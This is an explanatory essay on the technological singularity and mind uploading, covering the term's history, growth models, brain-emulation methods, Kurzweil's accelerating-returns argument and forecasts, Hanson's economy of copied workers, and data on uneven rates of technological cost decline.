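# Can the technological singularity and mind uploading be taken seriously as futures for humankind?

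## What are the technological singularity and mind uploading?

The technological singularity is a predicted time when technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life in ways people today cannot foresee. Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Scientists and science-fiction writers developed both ideas during the twentieth century. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who predicts both for the first half of this century, has done much to popularize them.

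Writers often discuss the singularity and mind uploading together, but machines could come to outthink people without anyone copying a brain, and a laboratory could copy a brain even if technology advanced slowly. The main link between them is the fear of being left behind. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, complained that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it staring at ultra-intelligent machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby-talk. Uploading was his way of joining the machines. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, wrote more soberly that people would probably have to give up their biological brains altogether to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems.

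### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician and pioneer of computing, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live in the ways familiar to them. Ulam's account is a one-sentence paraphrase written after von Neumann's death, and it describes accelerating change without mentioning smart machines. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function varies so wildly that it approaches no value, not even infinity. Nobody can now tell whether von Neumann had the technical term in mind or Ulam supplied it.

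In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. No one did, but the missed date counts against his forecast more than against his argument.

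Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the word its third meaning, a point past which the future cannot be predicted. His short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* is the earliest printed use recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining as a novelist that any story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

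Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge's reason was that minds above the human level would outpace humans much as humans outpace animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. Vinge distinguished this idea from that of von Neumann, who seemed to have in mind ordinary progress, only faster. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get "a glut of technical riches" that it never properly absorbed.

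The three meanings describe things that can happen separately. Technology could speed up for another century without producing a superhuman machine. An intelligence explosion could stop at a level people could still follow. And people have often failed to foresee their future for more ordinary reasons than superintelligence. After almost a decade of study, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) nonetheless concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that all careful accounts of the singularity share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Everyday use is looser. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" while describing the change as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which keeps the acceleration but drops the discontinuity.

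### Three kinds of growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a sensible value, as 1/x does when x is zero. Only some kinds of growth can lead to such a point. For example, three kinds of growth could each take a quantity, such as an economy's output, from 1 to 2 in fifty years.

Under exponential growth the percentage rate never changes. Here it is about 1.4 per cent a year, and the size after *t* years is 2^(*t*/50). Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with size. At size 1 the quantity grows at 1 per cent a year, at size 2 at 2 per cent, and at size 10 at 10 per cent, which gives a size of 100/(100 − *t*) after *t* years. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a limit. With a limit of 4, the formula here is 4/(1 + 3^(1 − *t*/50)).

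| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 75 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.54 |
| 90 | 3.48 | 10.00 | 2.83 |
| 99 | 3.94 | 100.00 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 4.00 | no value | 3.00 |
| 200 | 16.00 | no value | 3.86 |

The hyperbolic column breaks down at year 100 because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Exponential growth doubles the quantity every fifty years, so a trillionfold increase takes forty doublings, or two thousand years, and the quantity is still finite. Hyperbolic growth takes fifty years for the first doubling, twenty-five for the second, twelve and a half for the third, and so on. This infinite series of intervals adds up to exactly one hundred years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 100. At year 100 the formula divides by zero, which the other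 two formulas never do.

No real economy or computer can be infinitely large, so a hyperbolic formula that fits past data must fail at some point before its own singularity. The formula does not predict what happens instead. Choosing a formula is also difficult, because the three columns in the table stay within about ten per cent of one another up to year 50, and a forecaster with slightly noisy data could pick any of them.

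Vinge's singularity does not depend on growth becoming infinite. He wrote of "an exponential runaway", and an exponential curve stays finite at every date. Eden traces the modern use of the word to black holes rather than mathematics. Light cannot escape from inside a black hole's event horizon, so an outside observer cannot see past it. The future after superintelligence would be hidden in a similar way.

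### Three ways to upload a brain

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells through branching fibres and sends its own along another fibre, the axon. Neurons signal to each other at junctions called synapses, which differ in strength and change as an animal learns. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections. Scientists have complete connectomes of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, which has over 140,000, according to *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The human brain is far larger. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimate that it has at least a hundred trillion synaptic strengths. The field still uses this Oxford technical report as its starting point.

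The idea of transferring a mind from neurons to another material is older than the digital computer. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it to the British scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells one at a time with synthetic parts, and thought this "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness". Chalmers describes three procedures a modern version might follow.

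Destructive scanning begins with a frozen or chemically fixed brain. A machine slices it into thin layers and records where the neurons lie in each layer and how they connect. Technicians then load the data into a computer model that also contains rules for how neurons behave. The original brain does not survive. This procedure is the closest of the three to existing laboratory work. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers who map animal brains cut them, after death, into sections often just tens of nanometres thick.

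Gradual replacement swaps the brain for a computer piece by piece while the patient stays awake. Moravec gave the best-known account in *Mind Children* (1988) and retold it in *After Life*. A robot surgeon opens the patient's skull and lays its hand, which is full of microscopic instruments, on the surface of the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models that layer of tissue. The program runs alongside the living layer on the same inputs, and the surgeon adjusts it until its signals match the layer's almost perfectly. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override what the layer sends to the rest of the brain and substitute the program's output. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the idle cells, and moves down to the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts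 the hand away, the body dies, and after a moment of quiet and dark the patient wakes in a new artificial body.

The button is the clever part of the story but also its weak point, because a program that reproduced every signal would lead the patient to report that nothing had changed, whether or not anything had. The operation is also harder to engineer than slicing. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that anyone would do it this way first, because the equipment would have to scan a living, moving brain while working as part of it. They also reasoned that anyone with such equipment could use it to scan a brain by taking it apart.

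Nondestructive scanning would leave the original person alive while a copy ran on a computer. Chalmers imagines something like today's magnetic resonance imaging, but fine enough to record single synapses, and notes that no such technology is on the horizon. The idea matters even as a thought experiment because it produces two beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave, who could each claim to be the original person.

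### Emulation and simulation

A program can act like a person without working like one, so brain researchers distinguish simulation from emulation. In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of those results.

They also state the distinction formally. Suppose a system has an internal state *x*, and a rule *f* turns its present state and its input into its next state. A second system simulates it if the same inputs lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first system if its own rule is also *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. For example, one program might multiply by looking up answers in a stored table that ends at 12 × 12, while another does the arithmetic. Both give the same answers for products in the table, but the first has no answer for 13 × 14.

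Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up a memory, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

Whole brain emulation means a computer model that reproduces the working parts of one particular brain and their interactions, whatever those parts turn out to be. Every emulation works at some level of detail. Software that emulates an old computer, for example, reproduces what its processor did with the stored data but ignores the electrical currents in the chips. The right level for brains is unknown, which Zanichelli and colleagues call a central unresolved question. Connections between neurons may be enough, or a faithful model may also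 need particular proteins, hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Moravec's surgeon checks only the signals that leave each layer, and a mere simulation of the layer could pass that test.

### Two senses of "information"

Both the singularity and uploading rely on the idea of information, a word with two easily confused senses. The American engineer Claude Shannon defined one of them precisely in 1948. His measure depends on how unpredictable a signal is, not on what it means. If the possible messages have probabilities *p*, the average information per message is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*, in units called bits. A fair coin toss yields one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields about 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to predict. Letters typed at random yield about 4.7 bits each, while letters in ordinary English yield closer to one, because a reader can largely guess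 what comes next.

In its other sense, information is a design or a set of instructions, such as a recipe, a blueprint or the sequence of a gene. This kind of information depends on what the instructions do when something carries them out. If the letters of a person's DNA were shuffled at random, the new sequence would take at least as many bits to transmit, but it would not build a person. Moravec uses both senses when he writes that DNA holds "about a billion carefully chosen bits of information". The billion is a quantity of the kind that Shannon measured, while "carefully chosen" refers to the design, which no count of bits captures.

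### What "taken seriously" can mean

Taking a future seriously may mean only thinking that no law of nature or logic rules it out, which is a much weaker claim than that it is likely by a stated date. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop whose participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological materials but disagreed about how far away the hardware was. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others conjectured that they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he allowed that it might never arrive.

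A future can also be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. Householders insure against fires they do not expect. Sandberg and Bostrom apply this reasoning to brain emulation, arguing that minds that can be copied would have such large economic effects that even a low probability justifies studying them. The argument depends on there being some probability of brain emulation, and it gives little guidance on how much study is justified or who should pay for it.

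Not everyone who believes in these futures looks forward to them. Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible, and that life after it might be "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possible outcomes. Chalmers thinks that an upload could well be conscious and leans towards believing that a person could survive uploading, but he would still hesitate to undergo it.

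## What do the optimists predict, and how do they argue for it?

Ray Kurzweil predicts that computers will match human intelligence by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and expanded their minds millions of times over. He set out his argument in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and restated it in the book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). The economist Robin Hanson predicts an equally strange world, but one in which brain copying comes first and causes the acceleration.

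Kurzweil's essay goes well past clever computers. By the end of the century, he wrote, nonbiological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the human kind, and "software-based humans" will keep backup copies of their minds. People who decline to join in will experience the machines as their "transcendent servants". He expects new dangers too, such as self-replicating robots that get out of hand, but thinks the benefits will outweigh them. His case has five premises:

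1. Technology is an evolutionary process. Engineers use the tools of one generation to design the next, so progress speeds up as it accumulates.
2. Every method of building computers eventually runs out, and inventors replace it with another. Each method follows an S-curve, but the curves join into one continuing exponential.
3. Computers will therefore pass the processing capacity of the human brain, at a date that anyone can read off the curve.
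4. Scanning the brain will supply the software to go with the hardware.
5. A person is a pattern of matter and energy, not a particular set of atoms, so the pattern could move to another material.

The singularity depends on everything in this list except the claim about persons. Uploading depends on that claim, and on fast computers and brain scans. Slower growth in technology would only delay uploading.

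### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the first two premises the law of accelerating returns. In the 2001 version, it covers every evolutionary process, living or technological. For example, evolution sped up after DNA gave organisms a way to record successful experiments. Then one species began to make tools and used them to make better tools. In *The Singularity*, a talk from the same period, Kurzweil said that the first computer designers drew their circuits with pen and paper, whereas their successors use computers to design a complex machine in a couple of days.

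By 2024 Kurzweil had narrowed his wording, writing that information technologies "get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next stage". This is easier to defend, since nobody has a good measure of evolutionary progress in general, but it leaves open whether houses and medicines will get exponentially cheaper as computer chips have.

In the essay, Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He concluded that a century of progress at the pace of 2000 would take only 25 years, and that the whole 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at that pace. His figures work if each decade counts at the speed it reaches by its end: ten years at double speed, ten at quadruple speed and five at eight times the speed make 20 + 40 + 40 years. Smooth doubling gives 67 years of progress in 25, and about 15,000 in a century. The larger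 problem is that nobody knows how to count a "year of progress". For most of history, Kurzweil relies on the gaps between milestones that he considers important.

Kurzweil supports his claim about computing with data on 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on each, after adjusting for inflation. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

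Those machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum, and then transistors replaced them. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth technology. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

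An obvious objection is that exponential growth runs out of resources, as when rabbits reach a new continent, multiply, and run short of food. Kurzweil replies that technological growth depends on things that do not run short, namely its own earlier results and the variety of human ingenuity and market demand. He accepts that matter and energy put a final limit on computing, but he places it a couple of centuries away. His reply gives a good reason to expect inventors to keep looking for new computing methods, but much less reason to expect them to find one on time. The joined curve stays smooth only if each new method arrives about when the old one fails, and Kurzweil's evidence that this will continue is that it happened four times in the 20th century.

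### The equations

The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil makes two assumptions, which in slightly tidier notation are:

*V* = *C*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *C*₂*V*

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers help people design computers. Combining these relations gives d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, where *W* is knowledge and *k* is the product of the two constants of proportionality, *C*₁ and *C*₂. Knowledge therefore grows at a constant percentage rate, so that *W* = *W*₀e^(*kt*), where *W*₀ is the starting stock. Computing power also grows exponentially, since it is proportional to knowledge.

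Kurzweil's data curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so he added a third quantity. *N* is the amount that the world spends on computing, and he assumes that it grows exponentially too, as *N*₀e^(*gt*). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing power in use, *N* times *V*. The growth rate of *W* becomes *kN*₀e^(*gt*), which itself rises exponentially, and the solution is a double exponential:

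*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*kN*₀/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)]

Put simply, each time spending doubles, the doubling time of computing power halves. If spending doubles every ten years, and computing power doubles every two years now, then in ten years it will double every year, and in twenty years every six months. (The final formula printed in the essay is a slip. It simplifies to an exponential of *t*², which accelerates less. Kurzweil's starting equations and the curve he fitted to his data both give a true double exponential.)

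The result depends mostly on the assumption that knowledge, *W*, grows in proportion to computing power, however much people already know. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones are made, so that d*W*/d*t* equals the square root of *W*, knowledge that starts at *W* = 1 reaches 36 after ten units of time. In Kurzweil's model, where d*W*/d*t* = *W*, it reaches about 22,000. If discoveries get easier instead, so that d*W*/d*t* = *W*², knowledge grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite after one unit of time. Exponential growth is the boundary between growth whose percentage rate falls over time and growth that becomes infinite in a finite time.

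Kurzweil defends the link between power and knowledge as conservative, arguing that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. But he has no measure of *W* apart from the computers it produces, so his data can show how fast *V* has grown but not that accumulated knowledge, fed by computing, is the reason. He also assumes, rather than derives, the rise in spending that produces the second exponential, and spending on computing can outgrow the rest of the economy only until it makes up nearly the whole economy.

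Even a steep double exponential has a finite value at every date. Kurzweil acknowledges this. In 2001 he called the singularity the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", and in 2024 he called the word a metaphor for a change too great for people to comprehend with their present intelligence. His claim that the world entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s is less careful, because a plain exponential has no such part. Where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

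Kurzweil's headline figures no longer include the second exponential. He describes his 2024 graph of computing power per dollar, which runs from 1939 to 2023, as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. The curve he fitted in 2001 implies a doubling time of about eleven months by 2023. A dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the new book as it had in 2005, but the old curve would have given a factor of about 220,000.

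### The capacity of a brain

To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil needed to know how much computing a brain does. He assumed that the calculations take place mainly at the connections between neurons, and multiplied:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He rounds the human race to ten billion such brains, which together perform 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second. He estimates the computing power that $1,000 buys in a given year with a fitted curve, 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second. The curve gives about 2.5 billion for 2000 and reaches the capacity of one brain around 2023. On this curve, the capacity of one brain costs a cent by 2037, and that of the whole human race costs $1,000 by 2049 and a cent by 2059.

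Kurzweil considered the estimate conservatively high, but he also argued that an error would hardly matter. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that tubules inside neurons carry out quantum computing, which would make each neuron far more powerful than the estimate assumes. Kurzweil saw no evidence for this, but replied that even if the tubules multiplied a neuron's complexity by a thousand, computers would reach the brain's capacity only about nine years later. A factor of a million would delay this by 17 years, and a factor of a billion by about 24.

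The arithmetic is right for his 2001 curve. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, and on that curve each doubling in the 2020s takes less than a year. With a steady doubling time of sixteen months, errors by factors of a thousand, a million and a billion would cause delays of 13, 27 and 40 years. Those delays are still short for such large errors, which is the real strength of any argument from exponential growth. But the reply covers only errors in the amount of computing needed. If neuroscientists do not know which brain processes to model, faster computers will not solve that problem.

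### Where the software comes from

Kurzweil said in his talk that without the right software, a computer with the brain's capacity would be just "an extremely fast calculator". In 2001 he favoured solving this problem by copying the brain's design.

He argued that the brain's design must be fairly small. A full record of one adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the genome that guides the building of a brain holds less than a billion, and much of it is repetitive. He put the compressed total at about 100 million bytes in the essay and 23 million in the talk. The rest of the brain's complexity comes from random wiring that experience then prunes and strengthens. Engineers would therefore need to work out only the general method of each brain region and could leave the details to learning. One weakness is that a genome works only inside a living cell, which contributes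 a great deal that the genome does not spell out, so even a short genome can be very hard to understand without knowing how the cell uses it.

Kurzweil also cited laboratory results. Lloyd Watts had written a program that modelled several of the brain's hearing pathways and could locate and identify sounds in real time. Researchers in San Diego had connected electronic neurons to living neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as an all-living one. These results show that some neural circuits can work with artificial parts. Kurzweil again relied on exponential growth to argue that such work could be extended to a whole brain, since scaling up is "what technology is good at".

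He predicted that by about 2030, the detailed scans would be made from inside the brain by billions of robots no larger than blood cells. These "nanobots" would travel through the capillaries, record every connection from close up, and transmit the results by radio. They could also replace the signals from a person's senses with those of a virtual world, and eventually add new connections to the brain.

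Engineers eventually found much of the software without scanning brains. The essay mentions in passing that computers might one day learn by reading all of the world's literature, which is close to how companies train today's large language models. By 2024 Kurzweil credited AI's progress to networks of simple units that extract patterns from data, and he noted that they can solve problems without anyone having to understand those problems first. This supports his forecasts for AI, but it removes his reason for expecting the AI industry to pay for brain scanning.

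### The person as a pattern

Kurzweil argues that a person is a pattern, because the body constantly replaces its atoms. He wrote that he was not the same collection of particles he had been a month earlier. He compared a person to the pattern water makes as it flows round rocks in a stream, which can last for years while the water changes every moment. If the pattern is what lasts, then he would continue to exist in a computer that reproduced the pattern of his brain.

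Kurzweil immediately raised a doubt about this himself. If someone scanned him in his sleep, started up the copy, and told him in the morning that his old brain was no longer necessary, he would conclude that the copy was someone else, "because I'm still here". He then noticed that replacing his brain bit by bit has the same result as copying it and destroying the original, although neither he nor his friends would notice a loss at any point during the replacement. He did not resolve the puzzle in the essay.

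### The dates

Some of Kurzweil's dates have hardly moved in a quarter of a century, while others have wandered.

| Event | Dates given from 1999 to 2005 | Dates given since 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level AI | 2029 (1999 and 2005) | 2029 |
| Nanobots in the brain | About 2030 (2001) | 2030s |
| Copied minds | 2020s (2001), 2040 (2005) | 2030s (2019) |
| Singularity | Shortly before 2050 (2001), 2045 (2005) | 2045 |

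Kurzweil's predicted date for human-level AI, 2029, has been his steadiest. He ties it to the Turing test, in which a computer must pass for a human in written conversation, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. When he first named that date, most people in the field thought it was far too early. By 2024 some forecasts had become so early that he joked about belonging to the "slow-timelines camp".

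Of the predicted dates, the one for copying minds has changed the most. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that by the third decade of the century scientists would be able to map every relevant detail of a human brain and re-create it in a computer. A summary of his 2005 book on the blog The Economic Realms gives the date as 2040. It puts the computing needed to upload a particular person at 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times what a general model of the brain would need. COSM's *Tech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil* reports that when the writer George Gilder asked him at a 2019 conference how long it would take to collect everything in his brain, Kurzweil said it would be possible in the 2030s.

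The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that he also expects an earlier kind of copy by the end of the 2020s, in the form of lifelike digital replicas of particular people. Each replica, which he calls "You 2", would be a simulation built from the person's messages, photographs and videos, without a brain scan.

The year 2045 comes from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The research group AI Impacts reconstructs his calculation step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil assumed that by the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all human brains together. He put the singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second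 and each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of the human race.

As AI Impacts points out, it is unclear why the disruption should wait for a factor of a billion. The group also notes that Kurzweil showed brain science growing exponentially without showing that it would deliver the software in time for the hardware. The pace he needs is also a difficulty, because going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between the early 2030s and 2045 takes thirty doublings, or one about every six months in computing power per dollar. At sixteen months each, they would take forty years, though faster growth in spending could make up some of the gap. Kurzweil has kept the date, but he now describes the event as the time when people extend their own minds millions of times over by linking them to computers. Nautilus's review *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) also says that this emphasis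 on merging with machines separates him from other futurists, many of whom use "singularity" to mean the moment when AI begins to improve itself.

### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Robin Hanson worked in AI research for nine years, concluded that it was very hard, and later became an economist at George Mason University. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994) he asked what would happen if computers matched the power of the brain long before anyone could write a program as capable as a person. By then, neuroscientists might understand small pieces of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, well enough to model each one. They could then scan a brain and run a model of the whole thing without understanding how it thinks. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows the language it uses.

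The resulting upload, which Hanson later called an "em", would act like the original person and could do that person's job. The economic consequences would come from copying. Raising and training a lawyer takes decades, but a copy of a trained lawyer could start work at once, and factories could build hardware for as many copies as someone would pay for.

Hanson illustrates the effect on wages with a contract lawyer who is an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if the copy would earn the minimum it needs for a life worth living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. So she, or another upload who thinks as she does, has reason to keep making copies for as long as lawyers earn more than the minimum. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down. Even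 if most uploads refuse to take part, a few willing ones can fill the market, so the wage falls to the lowest level that some capable upload will accept.

That level could be very low, since an upload needs no food or house, only a computer with power and cooling. Suppose running a copy of a lawyer costs $2 an hour, while human lawyers charge $100. Whoever runs one more copy at first gains $98 an hour, so copies multiply and the fee falls towards $2. If hardware then becomes cheaper, the fee falls further. Fees might stay somewhat above the running cost while the owners recover the cost of training the original. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand people had scans competing for jobs.

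Hanson accepts that most people would not agree to live like that as uploads. But copies inherit their original's values exactly, so uploads who find a hard life worth living would multiply until they made up most of the population. Governments could forbid copying, though he thinks a ban would work only with strong worldwide coordination and close surveillance. Humans could no longer earn a living by working. Hanson expects them to live comfortably off investments in a fast-growing economy, and he advises people to own something other than their ability to work. For people who own nothing else, he suggested a tax on uploads, which he admitted would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

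Hanson explains the faster growth in *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015). In a standard economic formula, output is proportional to *K*^*a* × *L*^(1−*a*), where *K* is capital, such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. If *a* is one third, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26 per cent. Today's economy faces these diminishing returns because it can build machines much faster than it can raise skilled people. Factories that make emulated workers as fast as machines can double both, which doubles output.

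The limit on growth then becomes how fast factories can reproduce themselves and make the hardware for their workers. Hanson estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, based on how long factories now take to make their own mass in products and on how much growth sped up when farming replaced foraging and industry replaced farming. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year. This growth is still exponential, and it does not require any mind smarter than a clever human.

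A critic at Econlib (2016) called monthly doubling an extraordinary claim for which Hanson lacks extraordinary evidence. That is a fair criticism of the figure. Copyable workers are a good reason to expect faster growth, but a factory that can make its own mass in a few weeks depends on mines, power stations and roads that nobody can double so quickly.

### One future without the other

Kurzweil's account of machine intelligence does not require copying a person. In 2001 he distinguished between scanning brains to learn their general methods, which does not require every connection, and scanning one brain to reproduce its owner, which does. Moravec, who hoped to be uploaded, also did not expect machines to become intelligent that way. He wrote in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* that directly imitating nervous systems was very slow, and expected faster progress from another approach.

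Even the fall in wages does not depend on uploading. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. The supply of computing power, which would set the number of AI workers, routinely doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. As AI workers multiply faster than the equipment they need, each additional worker adds less and wages drop. In another post at Econlib (2016), the critic who doubted monthly doubling argues that employers would choose to copy the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics with little private life, so an economy of uploads might look much like an economy of AIs.

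Hanson's prediction that uploads will arrive before human-level AI now looks doubtful. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he reported asking AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their field had come in that time. They typically answered five to ten per cent of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching it would take two to four centuries, so he assumed that AI would be less than halfway there when the first uploads arrived. AI has since advanced far faster. If it reaches human level before uploads arrive, AI workers will already hold the jobs that Hanson expected uploads to do.

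Uploading could also arrive without much acceleration. The boom Hanson predicts begins only when hiring an upload costs substantially less than keeping a human alive. An upload that ran at a tenth of human speed on a computer costing a million dollars a year would be a triumph for neuroscience, but it would be too slow and expensive to replace human workers. Hanson notes that uploads need cheap computers, good scans and accurate models of brain cells, and that the effect depends on which comes last. If cheap computers come last, people see the change coming and many groups enter the market together. If the cell models come last, a single discovery could bring the change about with little warning, because the scans and computers would already be available.

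## Is technology a form of information?

Kurzweil's best evidence concerns computers, but he also predicts almost free energy, very cheap goods of every kind and an end to ageing. These predictions require the rest of technology to improve the way computing has. O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, quotes his reason for expecting this: "everything is ultimately becoming information technology." He thinks, for instance, that once biologists can read and rewrite DNA, medicine will become a kind of data processing and advance as fast as computing.

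Part of the claim is clearly true. The design of a chair, an engine or a drug is information, a set of instructions that engineers can store as a file, try out changes to on a computer and copy for almost nothing. The bolder part is that machines will turn any such file into an object. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told the US Congress that nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, would "convert software, i.e., information, directly into physical products". He cited the molecular assemblers that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1986, tiny devices that would build things by steering chemical reactions.

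Cells show that something like this is possible. A ribosome, a molecular machine in the cell, makes a protein by joining amino acids in the order that a copy of a gene specifies. But it can do this only if the cell supplies the amino acids and energy.

Kurzweil expected most technology to be nanotechnology by the 2020s, because electronic and mechanical parts were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension. Over two decades, parts would shrink by a factor of about 31. A part three micrometres long would then measure a tenth of a micrometre, a common upper limit for nanotechnology. A part one millimetre long would still measure 32 micrometres, about half the width of a human hair. His forecast could have followed from this trend only if most parts had already been microscopic in 2003.

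### Unequal rates of improvement

If all technology were information technology, the costs of different technologies should fall at broadly similar rates. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies and estimated each one's average rate of change. The table converts some of their estimates into percentages and halving times.

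| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 18 months |
| Laser diodes | 30% | 23 months |
| Polyester fibre | 11% | 6 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 8% | 9 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 4% | 17 years |
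| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

The optimists are right that computers are not the only technology to improve exponentially. Of the 66 technologies, 53 became cheaper at a statistically significant rate. But the five fastest all store, send or read information, and they are far ahead of the sixth, polyester fibre, whose price fell by 11 per cent a year. Over twenty years, these rates would make transistors about 22,000 times cheaper, solar panels seven times cheaper, and milk a third cheaper. After inflation, coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, and American nuclear power became two or three times more expensive over the period that Farmer and Lafond studied.

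Their data are limited to the cost records they could find, many of the chemical records stop around 1972, and the figures do not adjust for improvements in quality, which matter a great deal for televisions. Better records would change individual rates but could hardly close the gap between those for transistors and milk.

Technologies missing from the list improve at rates that vary as much. Lithium-ion battery packs fell in price by about nine tenths between 2010 and the mid-2020s, or roughly 15 per cent a year. Airliners cruise no faster today than the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. According to Kurzweil, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by about 99.997 per cent between 2005 and 2024. Cheap genetic data has been very useful to medicine,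 but medicine has not improved at anything like that rate.

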